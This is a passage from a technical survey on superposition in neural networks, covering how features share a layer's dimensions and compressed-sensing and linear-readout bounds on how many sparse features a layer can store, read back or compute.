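where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all *n* features, including *i* itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator measures how far all the features together extend along its direction. For directions of length 1, some regular arrangements give these values:

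| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

In the 30-dimensional network, individual features' shares clustered at these values, at 0 for dropped features, and at 3/8 for groups of eight in three dimensions. Groups occupied subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature in a triangle interfered only with the other two features in that triangle. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model. Henighan and Olah later commented that the shapes often become cleaner when more features compete for the space and when training lasts longer.

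In every row of the table, the shares add up to the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which calls each share a feature's capacity, proved that the shares can never add up to more. This follows from a short geometric argument. Each feature *i* has a list of dot products with all *n* feature directions. Because the layer has only *m* dimensions, these lists all lie in a flat space V of at most *m* dimensions, inside an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per feature. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula for Dᵢ by |wᵢ|² shows that Dᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between list *i* and axis *i*.

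No vector in V makes a smaller angle with axis *i* than the axis's own projection onto V, so Dᵢ is at most the squared length of that projection. An orthonormal basis of V has at most *m* vectors, and the squared length of the projection is the sum of the squares of their *i*-th entries. Summing over every *i* gives the sum of the squares of all the entries, which is 1 for each basis vector. The Dᵢ therefore add up to at most *m*.

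The shares can add up to less than *m*. The directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" have a dot product of 0.6, so each has a share of 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74, and together they account for 1.47 of the two dimensions. The shares add up to *m* only if the represented features fall into groups at right angles to each other and the directions in each group spread evenly over the space the group occupies.

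The missing half-dimension in the cat example reflects a poor decoder more than a shortage of space. Scherlis and colleagues show that if features are uncorrelated and vary equally, Dᵢ is the fraction of a feature's variance that a reading along its own direction explains. But the weights (1, −0.75) read "cat" exactly in that layer, although they do not point along its direction. Another measure, the leverage score, is the corresponding fraction for the best linear decoder. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, define it as

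wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Leverage scores add up to exactly *m* as long as the directions span the layer. By this measure "cat" and "happy" have a full dimension each. The two measures agree on every shape in the table.

### How importance decides the shares

Scherlis and colleagues treat the shares as a budget. Each share lies between 0 and 1, the total is at most *m*, and the best division is the one with the lowest loss. If an extra hundredth of a dimension would reduce the loss more for feature A than for feature B, the division can be improved by moving a hundredth from B to A. At the best division, a small increase in share must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature with a partial share. The reduction may still be larger for a very important feature at a share of 1, which then keeps a whole dimension, and smaller for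 an unimportant one even at a share of 0, which then gets nothing.

To calculate the shares, they analysed a network whose *m* neurons each square a weighted sum of the features. Its task is to compute Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The solution depends on their kurtosis, κ, which here is the average of fᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability *p*, and its active values are uniformly distributed over an interval centred on zero, then κ = 9/(5*p*), which is 18 for *p* = 0.1 and 180 for *p* = 0.01.

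When κ is above 3, the best shares are

Dᵢ = ((κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

with 0 in place of any negative result and 1 in place of anything larger than 1. The number λ acts as a price, and takes whatever value makes the shares add up to *m*. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ and nothing if its importance is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). Between these limits it shares. The lower limit is about 12% of λ at *p* = 0.1, but only about 1% at *p* = 0.01, so sparsity greatly widens the range of features that get some room.

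When κ is 3 or less, which for these features means that *p* is at least 0.6, features don't need to share dimensions. The *m* most important features can each take one dimension, and the rest get none. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference between dense and sparse features to the returns on extra capacity. These returns grow as a dense feature's share grows, so it is better to give one feature everything, but they diminish for sparse features, so it is better to spread the capacity among them.

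When six equally important and sparse features share a layer of three neurons, the formula gives each half a dimension. If five of them have an importance of 1 and *p* = 0.01, the sixth gets a dimension of its own once its importance passes about 2.5, and gets none below about 0.02.

The exact threshold of 3 is specific to this network and its loss, and it assumes that features average zero, whereas those of Elhage and colleagues are never negative. The general pattern is more robust. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with squaring, ReLU and GELU functions. When features were dense, a feature tended to jump from having no share of a dimension to having a whole one as it became more important. When features were sparse, those of intermediate importance shared dimensions.

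The geometry of the two networks differs, however. The tied autoencoder forms many small groups of features, so its shares tend to stick at values such as 1/2. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and their shares vary smoothly. Neurons can be more readable with small groups, because some rotation of the axes leaves each neuron responding to only a few features, whereas no rotation does this for one large group.

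Elhage and colleagues saw a similar ranking by importance in networks that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The straightforward method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were sparse, the networks handled more than 20, and the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to nothing else.

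Some features shared a neuron with unequal weights. In a simplified version of what Elhage and colleagues found, a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then sends its result to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. Each feature produces the correct value at its own output, but when A is 1 it also adds a false 4 to B's output, whereas when B is −1 it adds only 0.25 to A's. Another neuron suppresses B's output when A would interfere with it, and the final ReLU removes the negative remainder.

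### Frequency and correlation

A feature's share also depends on how often it is active compared with the others. When Elhage and colleagues placed five features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, the features formed a regular pentagon with a share of 2/5 each. The other four moved away from one feature as it became more frequent, leaving it more room, and moved closer as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed abruptly. The rare feature's share fell to zero, and the other four formed two opposite pairs, which raised each of their shares to 1/2.

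Features that tend to be active together interfere often if their directions overlap, so in the toy networks they ended up at right angles where there was room. One larger network learned two sets of features, and the features in each set were always active together. Directions within a set were nearly orthogonal, while directions from different sets overlapped. An analysis restricted to inputs from one set would have found hardly any superposition.

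With less room, correlated features sat side by side, so that each one slightly raised the reading for the other. With even less room, they merged. Elhage and colleagues showed this with six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon in which the members of each pair were neighbours. As the features became less sparse, each pair collapsed into a single direction that carried the sum of its two members but not the difference between them. Features that are never active together tended to point in opposite directions, which does little harm because they would cancel only if both were active.

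### From partial to full representation

The toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions dropped most of its features over a wide range of *p*. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) asked how wide a layer must be to keep all its features. They trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the width.

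In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had the same importance and frequency. The first group grew as the layer became wider, and above a critical width every feature had a direction of similar length. Guo and colleagues call these two phases partial and full representation. Both involve superposition, because the layer represented more than *m* features at every width.

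The critical width grows roughly as *k* ln(*n*/*k*), an expression also found in compressed sensing. For *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 50 this gives 265, up to a constant factor of order one. The critical width comes from the same comparison as for two features in one dimension. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while representing it adds a loss that rises with the number of other active features and falls as the layer becomes wider. Once representing one feature adds less loss than dropping it, the same is true for all of them.

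Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it is proportional to *k* and widening the layer helps little. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference and grows roughly as *k*²/*m*, so doubling the width about halves it.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to be represented in a narrow layer, and the rarest were the last to be represented as the layer widened. This raised the critical width. Frequent features also had higher leverage scores and therefore less interference, and the overall loss fell. If real layers behave this way, a network that is too narrow should mostly be missing rare concepts.

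Individual shares can be very small even when a network represents every feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 160 features in 20 dimensions and *p* = 0.01. Each feature had a share of about 0.08, whereas an equal split of all 20 dimensions would give 0.125. Bal's initial test flagged features with shares this low as possibly missing. But the squared lengths of the directions averaged 1.40 and the reconstruction error was low, so the networks were representing all 160 features.

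Part of the gap probably comes from Bal's version of the formula, which doesn't scale wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator. Including the scaling turns 0.08 into about 0.11. The omission matters more in Bal's results for dense features, where all 80 features in a 20-dimensional layer appear to have a share above 0.9. With the scaling included, the shares add up to at most 20, so no more than 22 features can have a share above 0.9.

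### What a share leaves out

A feature can have a share of 1 even if the layer barely represents it. If one direction is (1, 0) and another is (0, 0.000001), both have a share of 1, because nothing else extends along either of them. Scherlis and colleagues note that a direction of almost zero length usually has a share near 0, since even slight overlaps with longer directions outweigh it. The exception is a tiny direction at a right angle to all the others, as in this example. Bal catches such cases by checking the lengths as well as the shares.

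The formula squares every dot product, so it also ignores whether two directions are opposite or identical. In either case, each of the two features has a share of 1/2. A ReLU decoder can tell features with opposite directions apart whenever only one is active, but no decoder can tell which of two features is present if their directions are identical. McGrath's confused features therefore have the same shares as a pair that the network decodes well.

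The share doesn't depend on *p* either. Two on-off features in an opposite pair each have a share of 1/2 at any sparsity, but the simple ReLU decoder explains 99% of their variance at *p* = 0.01 and none of it at *p* = 0.5. So one can't tell from a share of 0.1 whether a layer represents a feature well or badly.

Shares do predict vulnerability to deliberate attack. When features' directions overlap, an attacker can disturb the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input size and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, which is the inverse of the average share.

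An even division of a layer is not evidence of a good representation. Borobia and colleagues calculated leverage scores, which measure each direction's share of the space, for 40 matrices of directions from published models and tools, including 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Random directions divide the space almost perfectly evenly, which keeps the average interference under the best linear decoder close to its theoretical minimum. All 40 published matrices were less even than random ones, with interference between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a network with random weights came within 0.7% of the minimum. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the networks had learned, and is consistent with some features needing more room than others. But the scores measure shares among dictionary entries, which may not match the network's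 own features.

A feature's share depends only on the directions in one layer, so it also doesn't measure how much later layers use the feature. They may not use a feature even if it has a whole dimension to itself.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

A neuron can represent several features even when the layer has enough dimensions for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes place two features closest to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. Noise or pressure towards sparse activity can preserve this arrangement even though other neurons are free. This is called incidental polysemanticity.

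Such collisions should be common. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, while about 900 neurons would have no feature. Changes to training can apparently prevent collisions. In a comment published alongside the toy-model paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer reported a way to initialise and train toy networks so that each neuron had a single role. In some cases, this did not seem to reduce performance.

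Too little training can have a similar effect. Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where the best solution gives each feature its own dimension. At *p* = 0.01, 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn a direction for it.

Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how researchers look for it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text in a dataset. For two classes of film reviews, the sets of neurons overlapped by more than 60%, twice the overlap expected by chance. But both classes are film reviews, so many of these neurons may respond to something the classes have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related problem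 with words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will seem to combine finance with rivers, although the inputs only share a word.

A neuron with several roles and a feature with a share below 1 are therefore both weak evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions, since directions can overlap even when there is room to separate them. A count of the features that a decoder can recover would be stronger evidence. If that count exceeds *m*, the features cannot all have dimensions of their own, whether or not any neuron has several roles.

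## How many sparse features can be stored and read back

How many features a layer can hold depends on the decoder and on what counts as success. Capacity can mean how many directions fit in the space, how many features a decoder can recover, how many states of the layer differ measurably, or how many new features the layer can compute. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers use to discuss capacity. The values of these quantities for one layer can differ enormously and all be correct.

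### Room for directions

In a layer with *m* dimensions, at most *m* directions can be at right angles to each other, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. An easy way to find them is to set every entry of every direction to +1/√*m* or −1/√*m* by tossing a coin. Each direction then has length 1. The dot product of two of them is an average of *m* random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√*m*. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

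Large overlaps are very unlikely. Garg and colleagues use a standard inequality which limits the chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ to 2e^(−*m*μ²/2). A set of *n* directions has about *n*²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most *n*²e^(−*m*μ²/2). If this is below 1, at least one set of *n* directions must have no overlap larger than μ. The condition holds for every *n* below

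e^(*m*μ²/4).

With 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 squares that number, to about 780 million. With the original 4,096 dimensions, allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number from 28,000 to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

There is a limit to how small the overlaps can be. The Welch bound says that among *n* directions of length 1, with *n* greater than *m*, the largest overlap is at least

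√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))).

To see why, put all the dot products in an *n*-by-*n* table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to *n*, which is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues. At most *m* eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues all equal *n*/*m*, so the total is at least *n*²/*m*. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of *n* and dividing by the *n*(*n* − 1) remaining entries gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average.

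Three directions at 120 degrees to each other meet the bound exactly, at 1/2. When *n* is much larger than *m*, the bound is close to 1/√*m*, about the same as the typical overlap of random directions. Borobia and colleagues prove that for any decoder weights that give each feature a reading of 1 when only that feature is active, some reading must respond to some other feature by at least the bound.

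A layer that has room for many directions cannot necessarily store as many features, because it has to store sums of directions. If 50 features are active and each pair overlaps by 1/64, the other 49 can add as much as 0.77 to the reading for one of them. Different sums can also produce the same vector. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by giving red, green and blue three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. A dark red, with red at one third of its full amount, produces the vector (1/3, 0). So does a salmon colour with red at its full amount and green and blue at two thirds of theirs. No decoder can tell these colours apart, even though the three directions are as far apart as they can be in a plane.

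The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three primary colours can be present. The vector (1/3, 0) must then mean dark red, but the layer can no longer represent salmon or white.

### Recovery with a nonlinear decoder

Compressed sensing turns this into a general method. A common decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that would produce the observed vector. In the colour example, adding equal amounts of red, green and blue doesn't change the vector, so the candidates for (1/3, 0) are (1/3 + *t*, *t*, *t*) for any number *t*. The sum is smallest at *t* = 0, which gives dark red. If the decoder also rules out negative values, it correctly recovers every mixture of two colours, including the equal mixtures that a simple ReLU decoder reads at half strength.

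Looking for the smallest total is an indirect way of looking for the fewest active features, but computers can do it efficiently. Looking for the fewest active features directly can require trying a huge number of combinations.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, gives a condition under which basis pursuit recovers every list with at most *k* nonzero values exactly. Any combination of up to 2*k* directions must have roughly the length it would have if those directions were at right angles:

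(1 − δ) Σ fᵢ² ≤ |h|² ≤ (1 + δ) Σ fᵢ²

for every list with at most 2*k* nonzero values, with δ less than 1/√2. This is the restricted isometry property. The number 2*k* appears because two lists with *k* nonzero values each can differ in up to 2*k* places. If both produced the same vector, their difference would produce a vector of length zero, which the condition forbids.

Random directions very probably satisfy the condition once *m* is of order

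*k* ln(*n*/*k*).

The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose which *k* of the *n* features are active. There are roughly (*n*/*k*)^*k* ways, apart from a factor that matters less when features are sparse. For any one choice, the chance that random directions fail shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. To make failure unlikely for all choices at once, *m* has to grow with the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about *k* ln(*n*/*k*).

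Elhage and colleagues use a lower bound from compressed sensing to show that a width of at least this order is also necessary for their toy autoencoder to recover all *k*-sparse inputs accurately, provided its directions satisfy the restricted isometry property. A ReLU network cannot do better than the best compressed-sensing decoders, and may do much worse.

### One fixed linear readout

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input. A neuron in the next layer starts with a much simpler operation, a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for such sums to read back the features. In their setting, feature values lie between −1 and 1, at most *k* are nonzero, and every reading must be within ε of the true value on every such input.

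A width of order *k*² ln *n* is provably enough to store *n* features and read them back within a fixed tolerance ε when *k* are active at once. The proof assigns the features random directions and reads each feature along its own direction. If no overlap between directions exceeds ε/*k*, the *k* active features together disturb a reading by at most ε. Keeping the overlaps between random directions below μ takes a width of about 4 ln *n*/μ², so setting μ to ε/*k* gives 4*k*² ln *n*/ε². The width grows as *k*² because the allowed overlap is proportional to 1/*k* and the required width is proportional to 1/μ².

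A better arrangement might in principle avoid this cost, so the harder half of the work is the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order

(*k*²/ln *k*) ln(*n*/*k*),

even if the decoder's weights differ from the feature directions. Consider an *n*-by-*n* table that shows how strongly the reading for each feature responds to every feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of its rows that are independent of each other, is at most *m*. The mathematician Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *m* is too small, therefore, at least one off-diagonal entry is larger than ε/*k*.

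One such entry would do little harm, but Alon's result also applies to any part of the table that covers a large enough group of features. If *m* is below the bound, every group of about *n*/(4*k* + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. We can draw these pairs as a graph, with a dot for each feature and a line between every interfering pair. Turán's theorem implies that a graph with a line in every group of that size has many lines in total, enough that the reading for some feature responds to at least 2*k* others by more than ε/*k*. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign. When *k* features with same-sign responses are active at full strength and no others are, they shift the reading by more than ε although the feature it measures is absent, so the layer fails the test.

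The table compares the formulas for a layer with a million features, leaving out constants and the tolerance.

| Active features | Nonlinear decoder, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) | Linear readout, lower bound | Linear readout, sufficient width *k*² ln *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 500 | 6,300 | 35,000 |

With five times as many active features, the nonlinear decoder needs a little over four times the width, while the width sufficient for the linear readout grows 25-fold. By the same formulas, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold a million features with about 545 active if the decoder is nonlinear, but only about 17 if it is linear. These numbers are useful for comparing the decoders, but not for estimating a real layer's capacity. With a tolerance of one half, the constant in Garg and colleagues' construction would multiply the last column by 16.

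Adding a constant to each weighted sum and applying an activation function such as ReLU does not change the scaling. For yes-or-no features, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any readout that only has to be above a threshold when the feature is present and below it otherwise. An increasing activation function keeps the weighted sums in the same order, so it cannot separate two groups of inputs whose sums overlap.

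A threshold is still very useful. Shi and colleagues show that if features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best linear decoder explains only a fraction *m*/*n* of their total variance. That is half for two features in one dimension and 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. This is compatible with the guarantee that every reading is nearly right, because small errors add up over many features. With 50 active features and a million readings, a false reading of 0.1 on each absent feature gives a total squared error of about 10,000, while the squares of the true values sum to at most 50. Setting all readings below one half to zero would remove these false readings. For on-off features, a threshold therefore makes a linear readout exact if every error is below one half.

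The results also limit what one can infer from the angles between feature directions. Each feature's decoder weights must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the feature directions themselves can be almost parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding one shared vector to all the feature directions and a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to all the sets of decoder weights. If the shared vectors are three times as long as the original directions, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, yet the readings remain accurate if the layer is wide enough. This arrangement needs long vectors, because if all the feature directions and decoder weights have lengths close to 1, each feature's decoder weights must point almost along its own direction, and different features must be almost orthogonal.

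### Every combination or most combinations

The order *k*² requirement comes from guaranteeing success for every combination of active features, including the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared this guarantee with typical performance. They studied on-off features and a decoder that takes a dot product with each feature's own direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The decoder succeeds if its output is nonzero for exactly the active features.

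One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair of feature directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. If *k* features are active, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as *k*/7, and the reading for a present one can be as low as 1 − (*k* − 1)/7. A threshold separates these reliably only if *k*/7 is smaller, so *k* can be at most 3. Yet Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that the decoder recovers perfectly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

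When the active features are chosen at random, *k* overlaps of size 1/√*m* with mixed signs typically add up to about √(*k*/*m*), not *k*/√*m*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spread directions, the decoder recovers a random set of active features with high probability as long as *k* is below the order of *m*/ln *n*. To guarantee recovery of every set, *k* can be at most of order √*m*, even with the best-spread directions. Doubling the width therefore doubles the number of active features the decoder can usually handle, but raises the guaranteed number by only about 40%.

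Rearranging the typical limit gives a sufficient width of order *k* ln *n*, almost the same as for basis pursuit. Most of the difference between linear and nonlinear decoders therefore comes from rare, unlucky combinations of features. This probably explains why the toy networks of Guo and colleagues kept all their features once the width reached the order of *k* ln(*n*/*k*), even with a simple ReLU decoder. Training minimised the average error over random inputs, so unlucky combinations had little influence.

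Which limit applies to a language model depends on whether its inputs resemble random combinations of features. Often they do not. A chemistry paper, for example, activates many chemistry features together. If those features have overlapping directions, combinations that interfere badly may be common. But training could also separate the directions for this reason, as it did in the toy networks with correlated features.

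### Exponential or linear growth

According to some accounts, the number of features can grow exponentially with width, but according to others it grows only in proportion to width. Both results follow from the same formula, under different assumptions about how *k* changes as features are added.

If *k* stays fixed, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) grows only logarithmically with *n*, so the number of features *n* that a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions *m*. This is also true of linear readouts, because *k*² ln *n* is logarithmic in *n* too.

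Elhage and colleagues assume instead that each feature has a fixed probability *p* of being active. The average number of active features, *np*, then grows with *n*. Putting it in place of *k* gives a width of order *np* ln(1/*p*), and therefore

*n* is at most of order *m* / (*p* ln(1/*p*)).

The number of features is now proportional to the number of dimensions, by a factor that depends only on sparsity:

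| Probability *p* | Features per dimension | Features in 4,096 dimensions | Active on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 89,000 | 890 |
| 0.001 | 145 | 593,000 | 590 |
| 0.0001 | 1,090 | 4.4 million | 440 |

These values again leave out a constant. Making features ten times rarer allows somewhat less than ten times as many, because it takes more information to specify which of a larger number are active. Elhage and colleagues interpret the term ln(1/*p*) as a measure of how surprising it is that a given feature is active, and *np* as the average number of such surprises on one input.

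The figures assume a nonlinear decoder, or a simpler one that only has to succeed on typical inputs. A linear readout that must work for every combination of active features can support far fewer features at fixed *p*. In 4,096 dimensions with *p* = 0.001, the formula *k*² ln *n* allows only about 20,000 features. With *p* = 0.01 it allows about 2,300, fewer than the 4,096 the layer could hold with one dimension per feature. The number grows about as fast as the square root of the width, so wider layers hold fewer features per dimension.

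Neither a fixed *k* nor a fixed *p* describes language well. Sentences do not mention more towns when a model learns about more of them, which argues against a fixed *p*. The features the model adds are mostly rarer than those it already had. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people who presumably come up in far less than one in a million tokens. But longer and richer contexts may well activate more features, so *k* need not be fixed either.

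In an intermediate case, the most common feature is active on half of all inputs, the second on a quarter, the third on a sixth, and the *i*-th with probability 1/(2*i*). The average number of active features is then about 7 for a million features and between 10 and 11 for a billion. With these averages as *k*, the formula *k* ln(*n*/*k*) gives widths of about 85 and 195. A thousand times as many features would need little more than twice the width, because the later ones are so rare. In this example, *n* grows faster than any power of the width but more slowly than an exponential. To know how many features fit in a real layer, we therefore need to know how often the rare ones are active.

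### Limited precision

None of these limits would apply to a decoder of unlimited power reading activations of unlimited precision. Width alone does not limit how many messages a layer can store, because a single number with enough digits can hold any amount of information. Elhage and colleagues give a scheme that packs two values between 0 and 1 into one. If it keeps two digits of the first value, 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3752, and a decoder can read the first value from the first two digits and the second from the rest. The packed value is not a sum of feature directions, and Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such schemes widely.

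Precision does. If every activation lies between −*R* and *R*, and a decoder can distinguish only values at least *r* apart, each activation has at most 1 + 2*R*/*r* distinguishable values. Shi and colleagues note that *m* activations then have at most

(1 + 2*R*/*r*)^*m*

distinguishable states. This extends the earlier count of on-off patterns to graded values. A layer of 4,096 activations with 16 bits each can store at most 65,536 bits.

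This limit is usually much looser than the others. There are about 2⁷⁸² ways to choose 50 active features out of a million, so recording which ones are active takes about 782 bits. At 16 bits per activation, 49 activations could store this, whereas the formula for basis pursuit gives a width of about 500. The difference is partly because the information has to be stored as a sum of directions that a practical decoder can read.

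Extra dimensions are also needed to resist small errors. With exact arithmetic, 100 dimensions would be enough to identify 50 active features and their values, because for almost any choice of directions, no two lists with 50 nonzero values produce the same vector. But many very different lists would produce *nearly* the same vector, so a tiny rounding error could make the decoder choose the wrong one. The restricted isometry property is meant to prevent this.

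### Storing features and computing new ones

A network has to derive new features from old ones as well as store them. For example, it might need a feature for French legal text that is active exactly when the features for "in French" and "legal text" are both active. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many such combinations at once, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition. They proved that computing the combinations can take far more neurons than storing the results.

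Their argument again relies on counting. Suppose the network has to produce *n* combinations in whatever order is requested. There are *n*! orders, and the same architecture must be able to produce any of them given suitable weights. The weights must therefore hold enough information to distinguish *n*! cases, which takes on the order of *n* ln *n* bits. A network with a few layers of *m* neurons has on the order of *m*² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, *m*² must be at least of order *n* ln *n*, so *m* must be at least of order √(*n* ln *n*). A version of the result still holds if the network makes some mistakes.

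For a million new features this comes to about 3,700 neurons, again ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes the features with a width of order √*n* ln *n*, or about 14,000, when at most two inputs are active. Only storing a million features, with so few active, takes a width of order ln *n*, or about 14. A layer of *m* neurons can compute at most on the order of *m*²/ln *m* new features, which is about two million for 4,096 neurons. The number of weights is a better guide than the number of dimensions to how many features a network can compute.

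Adler and Shavit's network handles inputs differently depending on how many outputs they affect. An input that affects only a few outputs sends its signal to groups of neurons assigned to those outputs. The groups overlap, but different outputs share few enough neurons to keep the computation exact. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the usual way.

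The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out any task from a large family, but a particular task can need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, consider one fixed task, which is to compute whether both features are active in every pair of *n* on-off features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from the sum, so the neuron's ReLU output is positive only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read the result for a pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes switch on some of these neurons, but the average is still nearly right when few features are active.

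If the inputs are in superposition, this takes a width of order √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the tolerance. That width is well below Adler and Shavit's bound for the roughly *n*²/2 outputs. It does not contradict the bound, because the task is fixed, so the weights do not have to specify which of many tasks to perform. The omitted logarithmic factors can be large, however. When each input has its own neuron, the proven width is of order (log *n*)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs with base-2 logarithms.

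Hänni and colleagues show that a suitable network with random weights already makes every pairwise combination of features readable. Decoding "French legal text" from a layer therefore does not show that training produced such a feature, or that later layers use it.

Whether networks learn to compute in superposition during training is less clear. Shi and colleagues review three experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In the first, by Braun and colleagues, the network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

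Even when a good arrangement of features exists, a given training objective may not produce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the corrected task with two measures of error. With squared error, a network handled only half of the 100 features, but with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features, though the outputs were only about 81% as strong as they should have been. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and also found that the measure of error matters. The guarantee of linear recovery almost disappeared with squared error, but with the fourth power it held for up to ten active features in networks of width 400.

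### Where trained networks may depart from the theory

Most positive results assume random or carefully chosen directions, but a trained network's directions may be neither. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before at least one can no longer be recovered by any linear readout with a threshold. For all 40 published matrices they examined, this limit was 4 to 40 features lower than for random directions in a matrix of the same shape. Learned directions therefore seem to give weaker guarantees than random ones. But the calculation is for the feature that is hardest to recover, alongside the combination of active features that interferes with it most, and that combination may never occur in real text.

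The theory also tends to treat features as equally strong and important. In a real layer, interference of 0.1 could hide a feature with a value of 0.05 but would hardly affect one with a value of 1. The number of active features surely varies between inputs too, so a layer that works well on simple sentences might fail on complicated ones. However, a network only needs to make good predictions, so it can tolerate errors on features that rarely matter, and could hold more features than it could if it had to recover every one accurately.

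It is also uncertain which decoder a network uses. One layer of neurons can compute only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, as Garg and colleagues point out, so it cannot separately read an exponential number of features even if each is readable. Several layers together may do something closer to basis pursuit, but the theory for a single linear readout does not cover them.

Reading features back is harder for researchers than for the network. Compressed sensing assumes that the decoder knows the feature directions. A network's later layers can learn weights suited to those directions during training, but someone studying the finished network has to infer them from its activation vectors. Levine notes a mathematical proof that the activations determine the directions, apart from their order and lengths, if the features are exactly sparse and occur in sufficiently varied combinations.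 Features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates the second condition. A layer could therefore hold many features that the network can read but that researchers cannot list from its activations alone.

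## The different dimensions of a set of activations

Researchers can measure the shape of a layer's activations without identifying any of its features. They run thousands of inputs through the network, record an activation vector for each, and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. "Dimension" has several definitions, and for the same layer one can give a value of about 20 while another gives over 1,000.

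### Four quantities

The simplest quantity is the layer's width, *m*, which is the same whatever the inputs are.

If we place the origin at the average of a set of activations, we may need fewer than *m* straight axes to contain the set. This count includes every axis along which the set extends, however slightly.

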